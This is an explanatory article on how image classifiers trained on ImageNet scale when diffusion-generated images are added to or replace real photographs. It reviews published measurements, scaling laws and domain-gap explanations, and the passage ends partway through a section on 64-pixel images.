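# How image classifiers scale when generated images are added to real training data

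## Classifiers, generated images and scaling curves

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tench" or "school bus". It learns from labelled examples, which until recently were almost always photographs that people had gathered and checked. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, which appeared in 2022, provided another source of examples. Anyone can type a class name and generate as many pictures of it as their computing time allows.

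Published results conflict on how adding more generated images affects a classifier's accuracy. Much of this conflict comes from differences in experimental design, in the generator used and in how long the experiments ran. For example, adding about a million generated images to about a million photographs raised accuracy in one well-known experiment and lowered it in another.

### ImageNet and how a classifier learns

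Most of the large measurements use ImageNet-1k, the dataset of an annual computer-vision competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with 732 to 1,300 images per class, and 50,000 validation images, 50 per class. Some classes are hard to tell apart, since 120 of them are dog breeds. The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, voted on whether each one showed its class. The organisers checked 1,500 images by hand and found five labelling errors. They keep the labels of a further 100,000 test images secret, so papers normally report accuracy on the validation images, which are all real photographs.

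The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the percentage of test images for which the classifier's first guess is the correct class. One percentage point is 500 validation images. Top-5 accuracy is the percentage of images for which the correct class is among the classifier's five best guesses.

The software trains a classifier on batches of, say, 1,024 images. For each batch, it compares the classifier's outputs with the labels and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss. For classifiers the loss is normally cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. An epoch is one pass through the training set. Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, used 90 epochs at a batch size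 of 1,024 for one of their standard tests. On real ImageNet that comes to about 1,250 updates per epoch and 115 million images shown in total, counting repeats.

Describing a training set that includes generated images requires a few more quantities. The example column uses ImageNet with three generated images added for every photograph.

| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real set size, n | Real labelled images in the training set | 1.28 million |
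| Synthetic budget, m | Distinct generated images available | 3.84 million |
| Synthetic share, s | m/(n+m) | 75% |
| Batch share, q | Fraction of each batch that is generated | 50% |
| Samples seen, S | All images shown in training, repeats included | 115.2 million |
| Passes per image | S/(n+m) | 22.5 |

The batch share can differ from the synthetic share. In the example, half of every batch is real although only a quarter of the training set is, so each photograph appears 45 times and each generated image 15 times. The number of samples seen, S, can also be chosen freely. Here it equals 90 epochs on ImageNet alone. Training for 90 epochs on the enlarged set would show the classifier 461 million images, and part of any gain might then come from the longer training. Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026) note in *Fast and Useful* that larger sets receive more weight updates in their own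 comparison.

Papers also define "ratio" differently. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026), a study of small datasets, counts generated images relative to the real ones that remain in the training set, so a ratio of 3 means that 75% of the training images are generated.

### How a generator makes a labelled image

Most recent generators are diffusion models. *Cascaded Diffusion Models for High Fidelity Image Generation* (Ho, Saharia and colleagues, 2021) describes how they work. Training adds random noise to a real image in small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to estimate the noise in the image at any stage, with the squared error of the estimate as the loss. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes some of the noise that the network estimates. If the network also receives a class label during training, the label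 steers the result at sampling time. The paper's system makes a small image this way, and two further diffusion models enlarge it.

A text-to-image model takes a written prompt, whereas the earlier systems took a label. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests several prompt styles, including the class name alone ("Tench") and the class name followed by a caption of a real ImageNet photograph ("Tench, a man holding a fish"). Each generated image is labeled with the class named in its prompt, and no Mechanical Turk worker checks that the image shows that class.

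Almost all of these models have a setting called the guidance scale. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the method behind it. One network learns to estimate noise both with the label and without it, and at each step the sampler combines the two:

guided estimate = (1 + w) × (estimate with label) − w × (estimate without label)

A larger w amplifies the label's effect on the image. The images match the prompt more closely but vary less, which helps when someone wants one good picture but may not suit a classifier that has to learn how varied tenches are. Ho and Salimans use w = 0 for no guidance. Many later papers report 1 + w, so a guidance scale of 1 means no guidance.

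Some researchers, including Fan and colleagues, use an off-the-shelf generator as released. Others fine-tune the generator first, training it further on the target dataset. Azizi and colleagues fine-tuned two of the three stages of Imagen, a Google text-to-image model, on the ImageNet training photographs, for 210,000 and 490,000 steps. They did this because a class name can refer to several visual concepts, or to one that looks systematically different in ImageNet. Such a mismatch is called a domain gap, and sampling more images from the same model does not close it. Fine-tuning can narrow the gap but requires real labelled images.

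### Generated only, addition and replacement

Researchers use "training on synthetic data" to describe three different experiments. In a generated-only experiment, the number of real training images, n, is zero, and the classifier sees real photographs only at test time. In an addition experiment, the full real set is kept while the number of generated images, m, grows from zero, so the total grows too. In a replacement experiment, the total n + m stays fixed, and each added generated image replaces a real one.

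Adding generated images to real training data compares them with nothing, whereas replacing real images with them compares them with photographs. People often quote a result from one design as if it settled the other, but a generated image can easily be less useful than a photograph and still help when added. Azizi and colleagues found this with a ResNet-101, a convolutional network of 101 layers. It reached 78.15% accuracy when trained on real ImageNet, 71.31% on the same number of generated images, and 79.74% on both sets together.

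*Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) compares adding generated images with replacing real ones, on a much smaller collection of embryo images. Adding generated images could improve accuracy, but replacing more than 60% of the real ones lowered it significantly for every generator and guidance scale. Replacement appeared to do less harm in *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025), where the task was to detect whether a picture contained a bubble. With the training set held at 2,240 images, accuracy hardly changed with up to 25% generated images and was still at least 99.17% with 75%; only a fully generated set did markedly worse. Because the task had only two classes and accuracy was near the ceiling, any harm would have been hard to detect, and the result is weak evidence about classification with 1,000 classes.

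### Reading a scaling curve

A scaling curve plots test loss or accuracy against the number of training images. For real photographs, and over some range for generated ones, the loss roughly follows a power law. Fan and colleagues write it as

L ∝ (1/D)^k

where L is the test loss, D the number of training images and k the scaling exponent. Taking logarithms gives log L = −k log D + constant, a straight line of slope −k when both axes are logarithmic. Two numbers then fix the whole curve: its slope, and its height at some reference size, for which Fan and colleagues choose 1.3 million images, about the size of ImageNet.

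As an invented example, suppose three training sources all give a loss of 2.0 at one million images. In the last column, 1.0 of that loss remains however many images are added, and only the rest shrinks.

| Training images | k = 0.3 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.3 above a floor of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 million | 1.62 | 1.87 | 1.81 |
| 4 million | 1.32 | 1.74 | 1.66 |
| 8 million | 1.07 | 1.62 | 1.54 |

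With k = 0.3, each doubling multiplies the loss by 0.81, so the steps are equal on logarithmic axes even though the gains shrink on ordinary ones (0.38, then 0.30, then 0.25). Small differences in k greatly change the number of images needed. The source with k = 0.1 needs eight million images to reach the loss that the source with k = 0.3 reaches with two million. The source in the last column has an error floor, the error that remains however many generated images one adds. Up to eight million images, its curve looks like a slightly better version of the k = 0.1 curve, and noise in an experiment could hide the difference. By a billion images it is worse, with a loss of about 1.13 against 1.00. A fit over a short range is therefore weak evidence about what happens far beyond it.

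An error curve that follows a pure power law with positive k can flatten on ordinary axes but never turn back up. Some addition curves do turn back up, so a slope alone is not enough to describe them. Accuracy may peak at some synthetic budget (the turning point) and then decline until the mixture does no better than the real data alone (the break-even point).

### Classification accuracy score

The oldest long-running measurement on full ImageNet is the classification accuracy score (CAS), which Ravuri and Vinyals described in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (2019). They argued that if a generator has captured the distribution of real images, replacing the real training set with its output should leave accuracy unchanged. To test this, they replaced every ImageNet training image with a generated one of the same class, trained a ResNet-50 on these images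 and tested it on the real validation photographs. They credit the idea to at least four earlier groups, who mostly applied it to smaller problems.

| Generator | Year of result | Generator's training images | CAS (top-1) | Gap to real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 2019 | ImageNet | 42.65% | 30.44 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 2019 | ImageNet | 54.83% | 18.26 |
| Cascaded diffusion | 2021 | ImageNet | 63.02% | 10.07 |
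| Fine-tuned Imagen, 256×256 | 2023 | Large outside collection, then ImageNet | 64.96% | 8.13 |
| Fine-tuned Imagen, 1024×1024 | 2023 | Large outside collection, then ImageNet | 69.24% | 3.85 |
| Real photographs | 2019 | – | 73.09% | – |

BigGAN-deep is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator trains against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. VQ-VAE-2 compresses images into grids of discrete codes and learns to produce new grids. BigGAN-deep had a much better Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of realism on which lower is better, at 11.78 against 38.05 for VQ-VAE-2. But training on its images produced a worse classifier, which misclassified every validation photograph in four classes, including hot-air balloons.

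The last two rows are not fully comparable with the first three, because Imagen also drew on a large outside collection of images. Scores did not rise after 2023 as image generators improved. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 classifiers on 200 ImageNet classes, using off-the-shelf generators and class-name prompts. Classifiers trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) scored 45.5%, and those trained on images from Qwen-Image (2025) scored 9.9%, compared with 73.0% for real images. On all 1,000 classes, Bartkowiak and colleagues got 44.1% with unguided Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 8.4% with FLUX.2-klein, a fast recent model that they used as released. Neither group followed the CAS protocol, so these figures do not belong in the table. Still, the 44.1% result covers all 1,000 classes and used about as many images as ImageNet has,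 and it is more than 20 points below the lower Imagen score. That gap is probably too large for the training recipe to explain.

A high CAS does not show that generated images will improve a classifier when added to real training data. Ravuri and Vinyals note that a generator that had memorised the training set would match the score of real data. Its images would add nothing to the photographs the classifier already had.

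Ravuri and Vinyals therefore also enlarged the full real training set by 25%, 50% or 100% with generated images. Top-5 accuracy, 92.97% on real data alone, fell in nearly every case except with BigGAN-deep at low settings of truncation, a control that, like guidance, makes images cleaner but less varied. Some of those sets raised accuracy by about 0.2 points, which is less than the difference of up to 0.4 points that they accepted between two batch sizes. The ranking of the models is more informative than the gain. At the lowest truncation setting, BigGAN-deep had the worst CAS of all, 5.11%, yet adding its images gave higher accuracy than adding those from VQ-VAE-2, which had a much better CAS. A good score for generated images alone did not predict that they would help when added to real ones.

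The finding held at first with newer generators. *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?* (2022) simulated contamination by mixing images from a text-to-image model into ImageNet-scale training data, and reported that the generated images hurt performance by an amount that varied with the task and the number of images. The first large gain from adding generated images to full ImageNet came in 2023, when Azizi and colleagues used their fine-tuned Imagen. Accuracy rose at first, then fell as they added more images.

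## Accuracy when every training image is generated

As generated images are added to a fixed set of photographs, the photographs become a small share of the training set. With ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs and 64 million generated images, 98% of the set is synthetic. If batches are drawn at random from the whole pool, a batch of 1,024 images contains about 20 photographs, and a training run of 115 million samples shows each photograph fewer than two times, compared with 90 when training on photographs alone. The accuracy of a classifier trained on such a mixture should therefore approach that of one trained only on generated images. If that accuracy is lower than with photographs alone, adding more generated images should eventually make the mixture worse than photographs alone, even if the first ones help a great deal. Fixing the share of photographs in each batch avoids this.

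### Three generators and one classifier

Fan and colleagues measured how accuracy changes as a training set made entirely of generated images grows from 125,000 to 64 million images, using three generators with different designs. Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the image, which an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them) then turns into pixels. Imagen removes noise from the pixels directly. Muse represents an image as a grid of discrete codes and fills in the missing ones. The team did not fine-tune any of them on ImageNet. Imagen and Muse were not public, so the team used versions trained on internal data.

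The classifier was a ViT-B, a vision transformer with about 86 million weights that processes each image as a grid of patches. The team trained it only on generated images and tested it on the real ImageNet validation images. They first compared 54 combinations of generator, prompt and guidance scale at 1.3 million images each, then generated larger training sets for a few of them. The largest Stable Diffusion sets had 64 million images, and the largest Imagen and Muse sets had 8 million.

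The best prompts combined the class name with a caption that another model had written for a real ImageNet training photograph. The captions therefore carried some information about the real training set, such as typical backgrounds and activities, into the generated images used to train the classifier. With 1.3 million images generated from these prompts, the classifier's validation accuracy was 61.5% for Imagen, 55.0% for Stable Diffusion and 54.5% for Muse.

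### The fitted law

For each training source, Fan and colleagues fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes:

log L = −k(log D − log 1.3M) + log L₁.₃ₘ

The term in brackets is zero at D = 1.3 million, the size of ImageNet, so L₁.₃ₘ is the loss at that size. L₁.₃ₘ sets the height of the line, and k sets its slope.

The generator with the lowest L₁.₃ₘ is the best choice for a training set of about a million images, but k also matters for much larger sets. The exponent also determines how many extra images are needed to make up for a higher loss at 1.3 million images. At that size, the loss was 1.78 for Imagen and 2.23 for Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion would need about 2.1 times as many images to match Imagen if both had k = 0.3, and about 9.5 times as many if both had k = 0.1.

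Changing the prompts and the guidance scale altered k considerably, but no setting raised it to the value for photographs. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to the careful curation of ImageNet and to the validation images, which come from the same collection as the real training images. This shared source gives real training data an advantage in the comparison, but a user with real training data would have the same advantage.

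### The bend at four million images

The power law held from 125,000 to about 4 million generated images. Beyond that, the loss fell more slowly than the law predicted.

Fan and colleagues give exact accuracies for ImageNet-V2, a separate set of photographs that other researchers collected later for the same 1,000 classes. This second test set is a useful check because the team chose its best settings by their performance on the original validation images. The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-V2 in percent. "Captions" means the class name plus a caption, and the class-name column uses a guidance scale of 2.

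| Training images | Real | Imagen, captions | Muse, captions | Stable Diffusion, captions | Stable Diffusion, class names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 million | 36.3 | 29.1 | 23.4 | 22.5 | 22.3 |
| 0.5 million | 55.7 | 42.4 | 36.4 | 36.7 | 33.8 |
| 1 million | 66.7 | 51.1 | 44.1 | 45.3 | 39.1 |
| 1.3 million | 68.8 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 million | – | 55.0 | 48.4 | 50.7 | 42.2 |
| 4 million | – | 57.6 | 50.3 | 52.7 | 44.3 |
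| 8 million | – | 58.7 | 51.0 | 54.2 | 44.9 |
| 16 million | – | – | – | 54.8 | 45.6 |
| 64 million | – | – | – | 55.0 | 46.0 |

A classifier trained on 500,000 photographs was slightly more accurate than one trained on 128 times as many Stable Diffusion images (64 million) generated from caption prompts. With class-name prompts, 64 million images gave accuracy only a little above the 45.1% reached with 250,000 photographs. Imagen did better, but a classifier trained on 8 million of its images was still much less accurate than one trained on one million photographs.

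Accuracy on the caption curve rose 8.6 points when the training set doubled from 0.5 to 1 million images, 5.4 points from 1 to 2 million, and 2.0 points from 2 to 4 million. The next 60 million images added only 2.3 points in total, most of them by 8 million. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 images, so an accuracy near 55% has a sampling error of about half a point, and the changes beyond 16 million are too small to interpret.

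Extrapolating a power law from the smaller training sets would have overestimated accuracy at 64 million images. On ImageNet-V2, the error of the caption classifiers fell from 77.5% at 125,000 images to 47.3% at 4 million. A power law through those two points predicts an error of about 32% at 64 million, or 68% accuracy, which is almost as high as the accuracy from training on the full real set. The measured accuracy was 13 points lower.

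### Model capacity or a limit in the images

Fan and colleagues suggest that the classifier had become too small for its training set. Earlier work on language models found a power law between loss and data only when the network was large enough to fit the data, and a ViT-B might reach that limit at about 4 million images. To test this, they trained a ViT-L, which has about three and a half times as many weights, on the best Stable Diffusion and Imagen sets. Its loss was lower than the ViT-B's and roughly followed a power law up to 8 million images.

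Capacity therefore probably plays some part. But the much larger network postponed the bend by only about one doubling of the training set, and capacity doesn't explain well why the curves level off at such low accuracy. The same ViT-B reached 68.8% on ImageNet-V2 when trained on 1.3 million photographs, so it was large enough to represent a much better classifier than any that the generated images produced. Its final accuracy also depended heavily on the prompts and guidance scale used to generate the images. At 64 million Stable Diffusion images, it scored 55.0% with caption prompts, 46.0% with class names, and 26.9% with class names at a guidance scale of 7.5. The last of these curves was already nearly flat at one million images, with an accuracy of 25.2%. High guidance makes images more alike, which should make them easier for a small network to fit, so this curve should have bent last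 if capacity caused the flattening.

Two other details of the experiments suggest that model capacity may not fully explain the bend, though neither is decisive. In Fan and colleagues' experiments with CLIP, which trains on captions instead of class labels, the same ViT-B followed a power law up to about 64 million images. Their classifiers also took fewer training steps per image from 4 million images on, so some of the bend may come from shorter training.

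The alternative is that the images themselves set the limit. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Fake*, start from a standard result in learning theory that makes the idea more precise. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error − training error ≤ √((log|F| + log(1/δ)) / |S|)

where |S| is the number of training images and |F| is the number of different classifiers that the network could become. The bound shrinks as the training set grows, so a hundred times as many images make it ten times smaller. But it assumes that the test images come from the same source as the training images. For a classifier trained on generated images, it limits only the error on new generated images. The error on photographs has a further part:

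error on photographs = error on new generated images + domain gap

More images from the same generator push the first term down, and nothing in the bound says that they reduce the second. (The bound is useful only for its form. For a network with 86 million 32-bit weights, it is still well above 100% at 64 million images.)

In their 200-class experiment, Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained classifiers on 100,000 images from each of 13 generators, then tested them on new images from the same generator and on photographs. Classifiers trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images scored 79.6% on the generated images and 45.5% on photographs, a domain gap of 34 points. The scores were 95.5% and 19.3% for Flux-dev, a 2024 model, and 97.9% and 9.9% for Qwen-Image. A classifier trained on Qwen-Image has almost no room to improve on that generator's images, and nearly all of its error on photographs comes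 from the domain gap.

These gaps are not fixed. A larger set includes rarer pictures, which may teach the classifier something that carries over to photographs. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the ImageNet-V2 accuracy of classifiers trained on Stable Diffusion images rose from 22.5% to 55.0%. Still, the gaps show how a curve can flatten far below the real-data level even when the network has enough capacity.

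Stable Diffusion's autoencoder accounts for some of the gap. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed the real photographs through it without generating anything, then trained on the reconstructions. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 73.0% to 70.5%. When they kept only the fine detail in the images, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 37.6%. Even a model that produced perfect compressed images would probably lose a couple of points, because those images would still have to pass through this autoencoder. That loss is a small part of the 27.5-point gap between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and real data.

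A larger part seems to come from photographs unlike anything the generator usually produces. The same team measured coverage, the fraction of real images with at least one generated image nearby in the feature space of a separate vision model. Classifiers trained on images from low-coverage generators tended to be worse. Fan and colleagues also found classes for which Stable Diffusion often drew the wrong thing, and they name this as the main reason generated images scale worse than photographs. Generating more images of such a class adds more wrong examples.

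Repeated prompts may also contribute to the bend. ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs, so if each supplied one caption, a set of 4 million images used every caption about three times and a set of 64 million used it 50 times. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues made five images from each caption instead of one, the benefit of extra images shrank for several newer generators. Repetition cannot fully explain the bend, because the curves also flattened for images generated from class names, which reused the same 1,000 prompts from the beginning.

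On balance, the limit in the images is a better explanation than capacity or training length, because it accounts for the very different accuracies at which the same classifier levelled off. Capacity and training length may have shifted where the curve bent. Training a ViT-L on 64 million generated images, with the number of steps scaled in proportion, would be a more direct test. If its accuracy on ImageNet-V2 stayed near 55%, that would nearly rule out capacity as the main cause.

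### A generator fine-tuned on ImageNet

If the generated images are limiting accuracy, then images closer to ImageNet's should raise it. Yuan and colleagues modified Stable Diffusion 1.5 to produce such images. They fine-tuned it on the ImageNet training photographs with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also added a loss term that penalises differences between generated and real images in their average compressed features. Each prompt contained the class name, a caption of a real image and an average of visual features from real images of that class. Generation started from the compressed version of a real photograph instead of pure noise.

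They then trained a ResNet-50 only on the generated images, in sets of one to ten times the size of ImageNet.

| Training set | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, 1× (1.3 million) | 70.9% | 67.2% |
| Generated, 2× (2.6 million) | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| Generated, 5× (6.4 million) | 74.5% | 71.1% |
| Generated, 10× (13 million) | 76.0% | 73.0% |
| Real, 1× (1.3 million) | 79.6% | 74.7% |

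Three repetitions of the 1× experiment gave 70.9%, 70.6% and 70.9%, so the gains are much larger than the variation between runs. The accuracy curve also has no clear bend. Validation accuracy rose by 2.0 points at the first doubling and by 1.5 points at the last, from 6.4 to 13 million images.

A ResNet-50 kept improving well past 4 million generated images, which is further evidence against capacity as the main limit. It has about 25 million weights, less than a third as many as a ViT-B, so if capacity were the main limit, it should have stopped improving sooner than the ViT-B. The comparison is imperfect because the two networks have different designs and the teams used different training recipes, but both teams generated their images with a version of Stable Diffusion. The clearest difference between the two experiments is how closely the images followed ImageNet.

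The generated images followed the real training data very closely, which limits what the result shows. In a smaller test with 100 classes, images from unmodified Stable Diffusion gave 66.0% accuracy. Fine-tuning alone raised this to 73.3%, starting from real photographs without fine-tuning raised it to 76.3%, and all the changes together raised it to 80.0%. The largest single gain came from basing each generated image on a real one. When the generated set was ten times the size of ImageNet, it contained about ten variations on every photograph. Yuan and colleagues trained the classifier without photographs, but generating the images required the full real training set, so the curve gives little indication of what someone without that set could achieve.

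The accuracy reached with generated images alone matters more to someone who has all of ImageNet and wants to add to it. A mixture made up almost entirely of such images would approach an accuracy of about 76%, 3.6 points below real data alone, so any eventual decline should be mild. If accuracy kept rising by 1.5 points with each doubling of the generated set, it would match that of real data at about 68 million generated images. This assumes that the gain stays constant over more than two further doublings, which Fan and colleagues' curves give good reason to doubt. On easier subsets of ImageNet, generated images did overtake real ones, when the generated set was 2.5 times the size of the real set with 10 classes and 6.5 times with 100 classes.

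Yuan and colleagues' classifier reached 70.9% at 1×, and Azizi and colleagues' classifier, trained on images from their fine-tuned Imagen, reached 69.24%. These results are not directly comparable because the training recipes differ. With real photographs, Yuan and colleagues' recipe gave 79.6% and Azizi and colleagues' gave 73.09%, so the Imagen classifier was closer to its real-data baseline (3.9 points below, compared with 8.7).

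### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) trained a ViT-B classifier on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an off-the-shelf generator. They compared randomly generated sets of up to 13 million images with sets generated to be hard for the classifier. All runs in this comparison had 100,000 training steps. The classifier did better with 640,000 targeted images than with 13 million random ones. Most of the random images were evidently redundant, so the limit on accuracy again seems more likely to lie in the images than in the network.

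Targeting the images hardly raised the final accuracy, though. In longer runs, training on 9.1 million targeted images gave 55.1% accuracy on the ImageNet validation set, against 54% for Fan and colleagues' 64 million random images generated from class-name prompts. Training on real photographs gave 82.6%.

Newer off-the-shelf generators have not raised accuracy either, at least with class-name prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the oldest of the 13 that Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested and still came first, ahead of Stable Diffusion 3.0 from 2024 with 39.4%. Their training sets had 100,000 images, so classifiers trained on a newer model's images could in principle start with lower accuracy and improve faster as millions more images are added. But many of these classifiers already score 95% or more on images from their own generator, which makes faster improvement unlikely with the same prompts.

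## Accuracy when generated images are added to all of ImageNet

Azizi and colleagues added increasing numbers of generated images to all of ImageNet and found that accuracy rose and then fell.

### From 1.2 to 12 million training images

The team kept every ImageNet photograph in the training set and added images from their fine-tuned Imagen in nine steps of 1.2 million, roughly the size of ImageNet. The prompts were class names of one or two words. Each step matched ImageNet's number of images per class, so the class balance never changed. The team set guidance to 1.25 for the first of Imagen's three stages, far below the usual 10, because classifiers did better with the more varied images this produced.

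The classifier was a ResNet-50 with a stronger training recipe than the one used for CAS. It trained for 130 epochs with a smoother learning-rate schedule and more heavily altered training images, and reached 76.39% accuracy on photographs alone, compared with 73.09% for the CAS recipe. The team ran the experiment once with generated images 256 pixels wide and once with images 1024 pixels wide, which had also passed through Imagen's third stage. They shrank the larger images before training, so the classifier trained on both at the same size.

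| Total images | Generated per photograph | Synthetic share | Top-1, 256 pixels | Change | Top-1, 1024 pixels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 0 | 0% | 76.39% | – | 76.39% | – |
| 2.4 million | 1 | 50% | 77.61% | +1.22 | 78.12% | +1.73 |
| 3.6 million | 2 | 67% | 77.16% | +0.77 | 77.48% | +1.09 |
| 4.8 million | 3 | 75% | 76.52% | +0.13 | 76.75% | +0.36 |
| 6.0 million | 4 | 80% | 76.09% | −0.30 | 76.34% | −0.05 |
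| 7.2 million | 5 | 83% | 75.81% | −0.58 | 75.87% | −0.52 |
| 8.4 million | 6 | 86% | 75.44% | −0.95 | 75.49% | −0.90 |
| 9.6 million | 7 | 88% | 75.28% | −1.11 | 74.72% | −1.67 |
| 10.8 million | 8 | 89% | 75.11% | −1.28 | 74.14% | −2.25 |
| 12.0 million | 9 | 90% | 75.04% | −1.35 | 73.70% | −2.69 |

Accuracy was highest after the first step, at 1.2 million generated images, and every later step lowered it. Because that is the only measurement between zero and 2.4 million, the actual peak could lie anywhere in that range. That range matters most to anyone deciding how many images to generate. Perhaps half as many images, 600,000, would have given the same gain or a larger one.

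Linear interpolation between the neighbouring measurements puts the break-even point at about 4.0 million generated images for the 256-pixel set and 4.7 million for the 1024-pixel set, or 3.3 and 3.9 per photograph. Moving the baseline by its uncertainty of ±0.21 points, the largest in the table, gives ranges of 3.5 to 4.5 million and 4.0 to 5.2 million. Either way, this is a large improvement on BigGAN-deep. In Ravuri and Vinyals's experiments, which used top-5 accuracy, mixtures with BigGAN-deep's best images fell below real data alone when they contained about as many generated images as photographs.

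Azizi and colleagues describe the boost as significant up to 4 or 5 times the size of the real training set, but this fits their table poorly. With four generated images per photograph, both mixtures were at or below the baseline, and with five they were half a point below it. The description fits only slightly better if the photographs count towards the total. A training set four times the size of ImageNet gave gains of 0.13 and 0.36 points, and one five times the size gave none. In the abstract of the journal version, Azizi and colleagues claim gains for up to three generated images per photograph. That matches the table better, although the 0.13-point gain is smaller than the uncertainty in the baseline.

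The 256-pixel curve levels off near 75%, losing only 0.07 points at the last step, while the 1024-pixel curve is still losing 0.44 points and is the lower of the two from 9.6 million images on. This is odd because the 1024-pixel images had the higher CAS, so a mixture made up mostly of them should also do better. The team made the 1024-pixel images differently, using 32 denoising steps in the last stage, compared with up to 1,000 in the earlier ones, and they had not fine-tuned that stage on ImageNet. Either choice could have left a consistent flaw in the images, but no experiment in the paper isolates their effects.

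Even with nine generated images per photograph, classifiers trained on either mixture did much better than those trained on generated images alone, so the photographs still contributed a lot despite being 10% of the training set. The paper does not specify whether its 130 epochs are passes through ImageNet or through the enlarged set, so it is unclear how often the classifiers saw each photograph.

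### Stronger classifiers gain less

The team repeated the first step of the curve, with one generated image per photograph, for ten networks. They tested two of these at two input sizes. ResNet-RS is a family of convolutional networks that uses the basic ResNet design with a few added components and a much better training recipe. DeiT is a family of vision transformers.

| Network | Input size (pixels) | Epochs | Real only | Generated only | Both | Gain |
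|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 224 | 130 | 76.39% | 69.24% | 78.17% | +1.78 |
| ResNet-101 | 224 | 200 | 78.15% | 71.31% | 79.74% | +1.59 |
| ResNet-152 | 224 | 200 | 78.59% | 72.38% | 80.15% | +1.56 |
| ResNet-RS-50 | 160 | 350 | 79.10% | 70.72% | 79.97% | +0.87 |
| ResNet-RS-101 | 160 | 350 | 80.11% | 72.73% | 80.89% | +0.78 |
| ResNet-RS-101 | 190 | 350 | 81.29% | 73.63% | 81.80% | +0.51 |
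| ResNet-RS-152 | 224 | 350 | 82.81% | 74.46% | 83.10% | +0.29 |
| ViT-S/16 | 224 | 300 | 79.89% | 71.88% | 81.00% | +1.11 |
| DeiT-S | 224 | 300 | 78.97% | 72.26% | 80.49% | +1.52 |
| DeiT-B | 224 | 300 | 81.79% | 74.55% | 82.84% | +1.04 |
| DeiT-B | 384 | 300 | 83.16% | 75.45% | 83.75% | +0.59 |
| DeiT-L | 224 | 300 | 82.22% | 74.60% | 83.05% | +0.83 |

(The generated-only score for ResNet-50 is identical to its CAS, so it probably comes from the weaker 90-epoch recipe.)

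Every network became more accurate, but among the convolutional networks the gain shrank from 1.78 points to 0.29 as baseline accuracy rose. Better classifiers have fewer errors left to remove, but this explains only a small part of the decline, since the generated images removed 7.5% of the ResNet-50's errors and only 1.7% of the ResNet-RS-152's. The 0.29-point gain amounts to about 145 validation images, not much more than the uncertainty in the ResNet-50 baseline.

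The training recipe seems to matter more than the size of the network. Tripling the depth from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 reduced the gain by only 0.22 points. ResNet-152 and ResNet-RS-50 have similar accuracy when trained on photographs alone, but ResNet-RS-50 gained little more than half as much from generated images. The ResNet-RS networks also differ in design and used smaller images, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the recipe. Still, the longer training and heavier alteration of photographs used for ResNet-RS may well supply some of the variety that generated images would otherwise add.

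Transformers gained more than convolutional networks of similar accuracy. DeiT-B, a transformer, gained 1.04 percentage points at 224 pixels from a baseline of 81.79%, while ResNet-RS-101, a convolutional network, gained 0.51 at 190 pixels from 81.29%. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images and need more training data, so extra examples help them more, even imperfect ones.

There is a simple upper limit on any of these gains, which *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* states in terms of excess risk. This is the amount by which a classifier's expected error exceeds the lowest error that its type of network could reach:

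gain from generated images ≤ error with real data only − lowest reachable error

The limit holds because no training set can reduce a network's error below the lowest it can reach. A well-trained network is closer to that error and has less to gain. But the formula gives only the maximum gain, and a network far from its lowest error may still gain nothing. In the study's experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs, the most accurate network gained the least. On ImageNet, this was true only among the convolutional networks.

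The ResNet-50 gain looks less impressive next to what a better training recipe can achieve. Yuan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to 79.6% on ImageNet photographs alone, 1.4 points above the best mixture that Azizi and colleagues obtained with the same type of network. When they added images from their own fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, accuracy rose to 79.9%. That 0.3-point gain could be chance, since three of their runs on generated images alone also differed by 0.3 points. On ImageNet-V2, the same mixture raised accuracy from 74.7% to 75.7%, which is better evidence that the images helped a little.

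Accuracy gains were larger on subsets of ImageNet, at 2.1 points with 10 classes and 1.9 with 100. The gains on the full dataset may have been small partly because each generated image was a variation on a photograph already in the training set.

### Why the curve keeps rising at 64 pixels

Azizi and colleagues also ran the mixture experiment with 64-pixel-wide images taken directly from Imagen's first stage. With these images, the ResNet-50's accuracy kept rising up to 12 million training images, or nine generated images per photograph. At the same ratio, the 256-pixel mixture had lost 1.35 points.

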